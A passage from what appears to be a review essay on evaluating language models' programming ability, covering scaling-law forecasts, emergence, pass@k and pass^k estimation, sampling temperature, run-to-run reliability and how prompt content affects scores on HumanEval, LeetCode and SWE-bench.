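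They then fitted the line to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. They did this once for each test as a whole and once with a separate curve for each problem. When a problem had too few successes, the per-problem version also used the loss on a known correct answer. Date Understanding and Emoji Movie are BIG-Bench tasks. Emoji Movie asks for a film's title from a row of emojis.

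| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the separate curves missed by only 0.05% of the actual value. The same method missed by 2.9% on HumanEval with the other series, by 1.7% on the dates and by 19% on the films. An estimate based on one or two successes per problem is much less precise than 0.05%, so luck must explain much of the best match. The extrapolation was also short, to a model only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated across a factor of a thousand in compute.

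Even so, a forecast that is off by a few per cent is good for a model that solves one problem in twenty. Researchers had often cited the Emoji Movie task as an emergent ability, but with finer measurement its scores followed the same sort of line as HumanEval's.

### Growth that speeds up

Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, which a model has to pick up from four examples in the prompt. On five of them, log(−log(pass rate)) fell faster and faster as the models grew, so the graph curved downwards instead of following the line. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

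A curve can look sudden on an ordinary graph without accelerating in this sense. Suppose a task has two steps, and the negative logarithm of the pass rate starts at 10 for the first step and 1 for the second. Each tenfold increase in model size divides the first number by 10 and the second by 2. The totals for four model sizes are then 11, 1.5, 0.35 and 0.135, which correspond to pass rates of about 0.002%, 22%, 70% and 87%. The pass rate rises sharply between the first two models. But the total falls by a factor of 7.3, then 4.3, then 2.6, so progress is slowing on the scale that Hu and colleagues use.

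They prove that this always happens with multi-step tasks if each step follows the straight-line law. Fast-improving steps produce the early gains, and the slowest step limits the later ones. At best, the task follows a straight line, when all the steps improve at the same rate. Having many steps therefore can't produce accelerated emergence on its own. The proof doesn't rule out acceleration in single steps.

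Alternatively, they suggest that a model may contain several circuits that can each do the task. If each circuit follows its own straight line and the best one at any size determines the result, the graph bends downwards where a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. A two-circuit curve fitted the five tasks better than a straight line did, but this is weak support because the curve has twice as many adjustable constants and nobody looked for the circuits inside the models. If the idea is right, a forecast from small models could fail badly, because the circuit that determines larger models' results does not yet affect the small models' scores.

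HumanEval scores showed no such acceleration. Each of the unusual tasks had only 20 test questions, and the models were small, so these results are too limited to show that programming ability never accelerates. The contrast suggests that learning a strange rule from a prompt may scale differently from writing a short Python function.

### A search for jumps that could miss large ones

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, looked for emergence in three tasks other than writing short functions: fixing bugs in Java, translating Java into C#, and describing a code change in English. They tested CodeGen, a family of open code models, at 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, with 100 cases for each task, and found no emergent abilities.

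They fitted a straight line to the four scores and measured their distance from it using the mean absolute error, which is the average distance, and the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which gives larger distances more weight. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and they counted an ability as emergent if the deviation exceeded 0.10.

Their worked example contains a mistake. The four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, but the line they print, −0.018 + 0.007*x*, fits a last score of 0.10. The correct line is −0.0018 + 0.0007*x*, which gives a mean absolute error of 0.0012, as in their results, instead of the example's 0.032. The printed formula for RMSD also wrongly divides by the number of models outside the square root. With that formula, RMSD could never be larger than the mean absolute error, yet it is larger in every nonzero row of their results. They evidently calculated RMSD in the standard way, so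 neither mistake changes the findings.

The threshold is a more serious problem. Suppose that the three smaller models score zero and the largest one suddenly succeeds:

| Score of the largest model | Mean absolute error | RMSD | Above 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.120 | 0.147 | Both |
| 80% | 0.096 | 0.118 | RMSD only |
| 60% | 0.072 | 0.088 | Neither |

A model family could go from solving no cases to solving 60% of them at the largest size, and the method would still report steady growth. The largest CodeGen model is far bigger than the other three, so it strongly affects the slope of the fitted line, which hides most of the jump. If the jump comes one size earlier, RMSD detects a rise of about 33 points or more. But the translation scores never reached 0.3 on any measure, and a rise from 0 to 0.3 at the largest size would produce an RMSD of only 0.044. A straight line in raw size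 is also an odd model of normal growth, given that Codex improved roughly in line with the logarithm of its size.

The scoring makes the result even harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues counted exact matches with a reference answer, almost always finding none, and measured textual similarity with BLEU and CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. They ran no unit tests, and similarity to a reference doesn't show whether a program works. Chen and colleagues had already found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs overlapped considerably.

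The deviation exceeded 0.10 twice, both times because performance fell. With one prompt for repairing slightly altered code, the largest model began its answer with a comment, and the test program kept only the first line. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that prompt wording affected their scores more than model size did. They also note that Wei and colleagues had mostly seen emergence in models larger than any in this study. The study is therefore only weak evidence against jumps in performance on the three jobs.

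### How far ahead small models can forecast

The Apple experiments tested prediction on code more directly. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that a simple power law described the negative logarithm of accuracy. They fitted it to runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.5 points on LBPP, another set of programming problems. Scores on LBPP were lower, so the error was a larger share of the actual score, 13% compared with 5% on HumanEval.

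As with GPT-4, Krajewski and colleagues left the weakest results out of their fit. They used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. Their law can predict how an ability will grow once a model has it, but not when it will first appear.

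How far such forecasts reach is uncertain. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well the largest Pythia model would solve mathematics problems. They did not test code, but these problems, like coding problems, require a written answer that is either right or wrong. For single attempts at school-level word problems, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI's forecast spanned a factor of about 1,000. OpenAI sorted its problems by difficulty, which may have helped, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues recommend testing whether it does.

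They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. On the word problems, the constants in this formula were stable even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On harder competition problems, the constants were stable over only about a factor of 100 of compute. These forecasts were about as accurate as those made from compute.

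In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution to read and record the model's predictions at every token, such as whether its first guess was right and how uncertain it was. The model does not have to write its own solution. The idea is that a model may recognise the crucial steps of a solution before it can produce them.

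They combined these measurements to predict how 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters would rank on problems from USACO, a programming olympiad. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual one (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.25 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, the method extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with roughly half the error of existing methods. The ranking method needs real scores from other tests to set the weights of the measurements, and it predicts the models' order but not their pass rates.

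Results from small models can also mislead if the models are not tuned carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law for pre-training loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. To get an accurate law, they had to try 256 combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at each size. With four combinations, no law was visible. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. This suggests that badly tuning only the small models in a family could also produce a false jump, by making the improvement with size look steeper than it should. Even with thorough tuning, the law extrapolated well over only about a tenfold increase in size.

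The relation between compute and scores also changes as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits estimated from earlier models held for later ones on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. Where that happens, a newer model can beat an older one of the same size by a wide margin, and a graph that mixes the two generations will make gains from better training look like gains from size.

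## Separating ability from the number of attempts

A score can also rise because the tester allows more attempts. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 72.3% with a hundred, without any change to the model. Whether that gain counts as programming ability depends on how rare the working programs were and whether anyone could have picked them out from the failed ones.

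### Estimating pass@k

To measure pass@5, a tester could draw five programs for each problem and record whether any of them passes. The result is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number of programs, *n* (200 in their case), and counted the number that passed, *c*. They then calculated how often a random choice of *k* of these programs would include at least one that works. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

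pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the score is the average over all problems. Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

Putting the observed pass rate into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, underestimates pass@5 on average. With an observed rate of 0.3, the formula gives 0.832, which would be correct if the true pass rate were exactly 0.3. But 0.3 is an estimate from ten programs. The formula's curve flattens as the pass rate rises, so an estimate that is too low reduces the result more than an equally large overestimate increases it. The next table shows this for a problem with a true pass rate of 30%, whose true pass@5 is 0.832.

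| Programs that pass, out of 10 | Chance of this result | Chen and colleagues' estimate | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 15% | 0.996 or more | 0.969 or more |
| Average over all results | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The simpler formula happens to be exactly right when three programs pass, but on average it is too low. It treats the five attempts as draws *with replacement* from the ten programs, so the same failure can count twice. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate was still too low on average even when *n* was more than five times *k*. With this formula, a tester who draws more samples will tend to report a better score for the same model.

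Both formulas need attempts that are independent draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases of a single program as if they were attempts. An incorrect program that passes nine of its ten tests would then get a pass@2 of 100%, because every pair of tests includes at least one pass.

### Finding a correct program and choosing it

Pass@k scores a model as if someone already had the tests and could use them to pick a sample that passes, but a programmer who asks for a new function often has no such tests.

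Chen and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when they generated 100 samples and used the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. So the 100 samples included a correct program for many problems that Codex-S failed with one sample, but the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which program was correct.

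A few tests can close most of the gap between one attempt and many. APPS is a collection of coding problems whose descriptions include three examples of inputs and outputs. On its introductory problems, the largest Codex model solved 4.1% with one program. The researchers then generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three examples, and picked from these, which solved 22.8%. A perfect choice among the 1,000 would have solved 25.0%. The examples are part of the problem description, so the 22.8% is a fair measure of what the model and a simple filter can do together.

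Sampling more programs until one passes the tests helps less if the tests let wrong programs through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed HumanEval's own tests and ran them on HumanEval+, a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more sampling can't raise its accuracy above about 80%, and a stronger model that gets 85% right on the first try will stay ahead. When the researchers subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

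Without tests, extra attempts may be almost useless. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer maths problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model that scores answers, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

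### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The software divides the model's raw score for every token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the more likely one gets about 85% at temperature 0.8 and 99.9% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the model in theory always chooses the most likely token.

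For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, points out that the best temperature for a whole test can change with the number of attempts only because its problems differ. On any single problem, a higher pass rate means a higher pass@k, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred. The usual explanation, that variety helps more when there are many attempts, is therefore incomplete.

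Jeong gives an example in which half of the problems are easy and half are hard. As the temperature goes from 0 to 1, the pass rate on easy problems falls from 60% to 30%, and on hard ones it rises from 25% to 40%. With one attempt, the overall pass rate is higher at temperature 0 (42.5%) than at temperature 1 (35%). With ten attempts, it is higher at temperature 1 (98.3%) than at temperature 0 (97.2%), because the easy problems are nearly certain to be solved at either temperature and the difference comes mostly from the hard ones. Jeong also constructs a case where the best temperature falls as attempts increase, so the Codex pattern, in which it rises, is common but doesn't always hold.

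Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured pass rates at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per problem at each. Their tests included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On nearly every problem, the model either solved it at temperature 0 and got worse as the temperature rose, or failed at temperature 0, improved up to a single peak and then declined. A test at temperature 0 therefore misses some problems that the model would usually solve with slightly more randomness. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but picking one good temperature for each number of attempts recovered much of that gain.

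A fixed temperature can also favour one model over another. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature range differed between the base, instruction-tuned and maths-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. With the same simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both 0.2 and 0. Setting both models to 0 therefore widened the gap between them from 32 points to 43. A fair comparison would tune the temperature for each model and each *k*, using problems that are not in the test.

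The Codex-S results have a problem of this kind. According to a caption in the paper, all the samples were drawn at temperature 0.8, but elsewhere the paper reports a single-sample score of 32.2% at that temperature and states that pass@1 was computed at temperature 0. If the 44.5% should be compared with 32.2%, then choosing samples by probability gained about 12 points instead of 7.

### What one success in many attempts shows

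Some researchers treat a rare success as a sign of latent ability. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts success in at least one of three attempts as capability and success in all three as reliability. A good argument for counting a single success is that chance alone would almost never produce a working program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^141 possible sequences of 30 tokens, and hardly any of them are valid Python, let alone a solution.

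But random typing is too easy a baseline to beat. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence some probability will solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. A fluent model that has seen little code is a more useful baseline. GPT models without special training on code scored near zero on HumanEval, even with 100 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues also tested models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts each. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had trained on less code. Fluency and luck were evidently not enough to solve these problems, so Gemma's rare successes suggest that it had learned something about programming.

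The same comparison gives a very different result in mathematics. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on maths problems over 10,000 attempts, presumably partly because many answers are short numbers that can be guessed. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object to pass@k at large *k* for this reason in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, which responds to comparisons of base and post-trained models. One of their maths tests had only 30 possible answers, so random guessing would have a 97% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries.

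This objection is strong for short answers and much weaker for whole programs, though it could still apply to a function that returns only true or false and has few tests. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind rare correct answers to school maths problems that the Llama model solved at most 10% of the time. The reasoning was correct in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. A tester could likewise read the rare programs that pass, to see whether they solve the task or only satisfy the tests.

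If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and a fluent model without code training never does, the first model probably has some of the relevant skill. That doesn't mean it can do the task when asked, or that more training would make it reliable. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can achieve after training.

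### How often every attempt succeeds

Very different models can have the same average pass rate. Dragoi and colleagues imagine model A, which has a 50% chance of solving every problem, and model B, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts, A solves 97% of the problems at least once, while B still solves 50%. But A solves only 3% of the problems on all five attempts, while B solves 50%. To distinguish such models, Dragoi and colleagues plot the share of problems whose pass rate reaches each threshold, such as 20% or 80%. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with more of the weight on the lowest thresholds as *k* grows.

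*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's average pass@k over a test can improve slowly with more attempts. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the average can improve much more slowly because a few very hard problems come to dominate it. Pass@k at large k may therefore depend on a handful of problems. The paper's data come from maths and from attempts to bypass models' safety training, but the same algebra applies to code.

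The counterpart to pass@k is the probability that *all* k attempts succeed, usually written pass^k. Its estimate from *n* attempts with *c* successes is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and reported both measures. The table compares two of their results with the values expected if every task were equally hard for the agent. DeepSWE-preview used a different scaffold here than in the temperature comparison.

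| Agent | At least one of five | One attempt | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 34.4% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Devstral-2, if all tasks were equally hard | 99.4% | 63.5% | 10.3% |

Both agents are closer to model B than the equal-difficulty rows would suggest. They solve some tasks nearly every time, fail others nearly every time, and succeed or fail by chance on a sizeable group in between. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the randomness, because rounding and how servers batch requests still vary. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent's output was identical for 93 tokens, then differed by a few words. One run fixed the issue, and the other broke the code.

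This also makes single runs unreliable for comparing agents. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

Newer agents also give inconsistent results across attempts. In *SWE Atlas*, scores were two to three times higher when one success in three attempts was enough than when all three had to succeed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing instead of programming, ran models eight times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks and all eight times on 44%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeded all eight times on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on none.

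In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on general assistant and customer-service tasks. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. A model that fails every time gets a perfect score on their consistency measure, so the measure is only informative alongside the success rate.

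Li and Murr's results don't show how consistently GPT-4 solved each problem. Their percentages are consistent with ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, with 1,406 of the 1,640 programs correct (85.73%) and 161 problems solved at least once (98.17%). That leaves 204 failures among the 161 solved problems. GPT-4 could have solved anywhere from none of HumanEval to 84% of it on all ten attempts, depending on whether those failures were spread across all the solved problems or concentrated on as few as possible.

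## Separating ability from what the prompt supplies

Prompts can change a score even when every model gets the same number of attempts. The term "prompt engineering" covers anything from asking for a reply in a certain format to showing the model a test that its last program failed. Scores obtained with these different prompts vary a lot as evidence of ability, because some prompts contain information the model would otherwise have had to work out or guess.

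### What a prompt can add

The table sorts the additions into five kinds. The examples are for `generate_integers`, the HumanEval exercise whose task is to return the even digits between two numbers.

| Addition | Example | What it can contribute to the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Reply with one Python function" | Nothing |
| An instruction to reason | "Think step by step before you write the code" | Nothing |
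| Solved examples | A finished function that returns the odd digits between two numbers | Anything from nothing to nearly all of it |
| Facts about the task | "The result for 10 and 14 is an empty list" | A clearer task, or a step of the solution |
| Results from earlier attempts | "Your function returned [10, 12, 14] for 10 and 14" | A specific mistake to correct |

Asking for a particular output format doesn't tell the model how to solve the problem. Asking it to reason lets it do more computation before answering, but the model still produces the reasoning. If either request raises the score, the model already had the knowledge it needed, and the plainer prompt failed to bring it out. This holds only if the instruction is general. An instruction such as "First cut the range off at 9, then keep the even numbers" gives the model the solution.

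Solved examples are harder to classify. An unrelated function shows the model only where to put its code, whereas the odd-digit function in the table needs just one small change to become the answer. Some facts about the task specify what the program should do, which any human programmer would need to know, and others reveal how to do it. Results from earlier attempts usually clarify what the program should do, but the model gets them only after it has failed.

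### Six ways of asking GPT-4 for a program

In *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, Hou and Ji (2024) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 tasks from LeetCode, a website where people practise programming and enter contests. A typical task has a description, a few test cases with explanations, limits on the inputs and a code template. LeetCode then runs the submitted program on its full set of test cases.

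Hou and Ji gave GPT-4 up to five attempts at each task. It solved all 16 tasks published before September 2021, when its training data ended, and did much worse on the newer ones. GPT-3.5 also solved all the older tasks but only 28 of the 84 newer ones. Hou and Ji suspected that the older tasks had been in the training data, so they based the rest of their analysis on the newer ones. Of these, 21 were easy, 36 medium and 27 hard.

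They compared five strategies for writing Python:

| Strategy | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task, leaving out its example test cases | 27 (32%) | 41 (49%) |
| Ask once for five different solutions | 31 (37%) | 40 (48%) |
| Repeat the full task | 35 (42%) | 43 (51%) |
| Send back LeetCode's error messages | 35 (42%) | 53 (63%) |
| Send back error messages and let GPT-4 run its code | 47 (56%) | 61 (73%) |

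In the last strategy, GPT-4 used a code interpreter, a Python environment where it could test its program. In a sixth strategy, GPT-4 translated its Python programs into Java, JavaScript or C++.

When Hou and Ji only repeated the full task, GPT-4 solved 86% of easy tasks, 58% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones within five attempts. With error messages and the interpreter, it solved 100%, 86% and 33%. Hou and Ji report these as relative gains of 16%, 48% and 120%. The gain on hard tasks comes from solving nine tasks instead of four. They ran each strategy only once, so luck may account for some of the difference.

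The effect of the error messages is the easiest to isolate, because Hou and Ji used the same first answers with and without them. Those answers solved 35 tasks. In its remaining attempts, GPT-4 solved 8 more without error messages and 18 more with them. The feedback included failed test cases from the same set used to decide whether a task was solved. GPT-4 still needed programming skill to find and fix the mistake, but it had information that the original task didn't include.

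With an interpreter to run its code on the example test cases, GPT-4 solved 47 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 35 without one. This gain came before LeetCode had sent back any errors and is mostly the effect of the interpreter.

Hou and Ji conclude that prompt strategies strongly affect GPT-4's coding ability, but in their study feedback and the interpreter improved results more than changes to the prompt alone. Without the example test cases, GPT-4 solved 8 fewer tasks on the first attempt but only 2 fewer after five attempts, so extra attempts largely made up for the missing information. Hou and Ji compare the benefit of these examples to that of step-by-step reasoning, since LeetCode explains each one. But the examples also contain facts about the task, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

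Feedback also explains most of GPT-4's lead over its nearest rival. Google's Gemini Ultra solved 34 tasks at the first attempt, only one fewer than GPT-4. With error messages and five attempts, GPT-4 reached 53 and Gemini Ultra 40. (Gemini had access to the internet and may have trained on some of the tasks, so its scores may be too high.) Models evidently differ in how well they use feedback, and a test with one attempt doesn't measure this.

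The choice of programming language made less difference than the strategy. With error messages and five attempts, GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks in C++, 63% in Python, 60% in JavaScript and 55% in Java. Hou and Ji report that translating a Python program worked better than writing directly in the other three languages, but this was true of all three only on first attempts, where translation was ahead by 6 to 18 percentage points. After five attempts, translation was ahead only in Java, level in JavaScript and behind in C++. The translations started from Python code that GPT-4 had been able to test in the interpreter.

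With its best strategy, GPT-4 ranked above 85% of the human participants in 21 of 26 contests. The comparison is reasonable because people can also run their code and read error messages. But the ranking reflects GPT-4 with tools and feedback, and it solved only 42% of the tasks when it answered a plain request once.

### Signatures and input-output pairs

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, 2025) measured the effect of individual additions to a prompt. They took 221 Python functions from GitHub projects and cut each prompt down to a description of the function's purpose. They then added every combination of five elements: the function's signature, two input-output pairs, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and the role of a developer who follows good practice. This made 32 prompts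 per function, and they ran each one three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral.

GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 47.1%, when the prompt added only an instruction to think step by step, to 57.5%, when it added the function's signature and input-output pairs. The signature had the clearest effect. The pairs significantly helped GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not Mistral, and the other three additions did not significantly affect any model's correctness. Khojah and colleagues call the pairs "few-shot" examples, but they give facts about the function the model has to write rather than showing other problems with solutions. Both additions that helped therefore supplied information about the task.

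The signature helped partly because the tests pass arguments to the function in a fixed order, and a model that hasn't seen the signature has to guess how many there are and what order they come in. Without the signature, models often got the number or order wrong. When the prompt included it, a larger share of the failed functions ran but gave the wrong result. Some of the ten-point range therefore reflects missing information that a good human programmer would also have needed.

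This affects how we should read Li and Murr's claim that GPT-4 needs no prompt engineering. HumanEval supplies the function signature and often input-output pairs, so its plain prompts are closest to the best prompt in this experiment. Removing both would test the claim more strictly, but it would also make some problems ambiguous.

The kind of function affected the results far more than the prompt did. The three models solved close to 90% of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, compared with 31% to 41% of those that relied on other code in the same class.

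Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of this experiment. On the 195 functions that can be compared across the two studies, adding input-output pairs raised GPT-4o's score from 47.7% to 51.6% in the original and from 42.3% to 43.6% in the repeat. Scores in the repeat were 6.5 points lower on average, a bigger difference than the pairs made in either study. Both teams used GPT-4o and the same prompts, so something else in the set-up must have mattered, perhaps that Rudyk and colleagues reached the model through a different online service. It is therefore unsafe to compare scores for prompts tested in different papers, as Li and Murr did.

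Rudyk and colleagues also argue that newer GPT models depend less on prompting. The pairs helped GPT-3.5 solve seven to nine more functions per run, but helped GPT-4o solve only one to four more. This trend did not hold for the two Qwen models, since the newer one benefited from the pairs while the older one did worse with them. None of the six models tested was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

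### When solved examples contain much of the answer

Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 prompting techniques with a plain instruction on ten software tasks. They used four models, about 380 to 390 items per task, and ten wordings of each technique so that one lucky phrase couldn't decide the result. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

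| Task | Plain instruction | Best technique | What the best technique did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 23.18 | 24.44 | Combined several answers |
| Fixing bugs | 36.26 | 36.02 | Had the model write its own examples |
| Translating code | 30.19 | 42.08 | Added similar solved examples |
| Writing assertions for tests | 25.24 | 65.44 | Added similar solved examples |

An assertion is the line in a unit test that states the expected result. For the last two tasks, software searched the rest of the dataset for the solved items most similar to the current one and put them in the prompt. These examples may have shown the model what kind of assertion the original developers liked to write, which it couldn't learn from a plain instruction. Some may also have been close to the answer.

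All four scores measure similarity to a reference text, not how many of the programs worked. The 40-point gain on assertions could come largely from matching the developers' style. The best of the 14 techniques raised the score by little more than one point on writing code from a description, the task closest to what HumanEval tests.

Some prompting techniques lowered scores severely. With the worst one, the scores were 13.45 on writing code and 0.92 on assertions. The required answer format may partly explain this. The models had to put their answers between markers, and when they left the markers out, the researchers scored the entire reply. A correct assertion in the middle of a long discussion would then get a very low similarity score.

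Solved examples can also reduce the number of working programs. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 42.17% on Java functions with no examples in the prompt. When the same three examples were added to every problem, pass rates stayed well below this, however the rest of the prompt was worded. Choosing examples similar to each problem raised the best pass rate to within 1.3 points of the best result without examples, but not above it.

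### Wording and newer models

Evidence on current models is mixed, and much of it does not measure pass rates. It mostly suggests that information about the task still matters a great deal and that examples and phrasing usually matter less.

*Think Before You Code* (2026) tests how models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, deliberate about software engineering. Adding examples changed the models' scores by at most 0.14 on text-similarity measures where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Removing the context cut GPT-5.4's score on one of these measures from 0.86 to 0.22.

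*From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites an experiment in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions of coding tasks lowered pass@1 by 20% to 40%. The drop is a poor measure of a model's sensitivity to wording, because the flaws change or remove part of the task.

Prompt changes that leave the task intact tend to have smaller effects. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), success varied only moderately across four prompts for writing simulation code, and the paper describes its systems as insensitive to phrasing. *VeriInteresting* (2026) tested prompts for Verilog, a language for designing electronic circuits. More structured prompts helped small models specialised in code the most, while commercial models were less sensitive. Models trained further on Verilog did well with plain requests but got worse when the prompt asked for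 explicit reasoning or a particular structure.

A prompt's tone can affect the code a model writes, even though it adds no information. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put flattery, appeals to friendship, offers of credit or threats in front of programming problems. They tested five open models, one of them tuned for reasoning, and ran each prompt three times. Prompts that applied pressure, such as warnings of "very negative consequences", were associated with less correct and less secure code than a neutral request.

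Wording can also change how long a model reasons. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that asking an agent to consider multiple approaches multiplied its reasoning by 3.0 when the request was concise and by 6.7 when it was wordy. Neutral text of the same length had almost no effect. Testers who compare prompts on a reasoning model should report the amount of reasoning along with the pass rate. Otherwise, a prompt may look better only because the model used several times as much computation.

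### Prompts that push performance below ability

Some prompts lower a score without making the problem harder to solve. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered individual words in HumanEval's prompts, and scores almost collapsed. The models had copied the altered words into their code, which then failed to run. If a misspelling changes a function's name, for instance, a program with correct logic can still fail every test because the tests call the function by its original name.

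Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs. This happened even when the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size.

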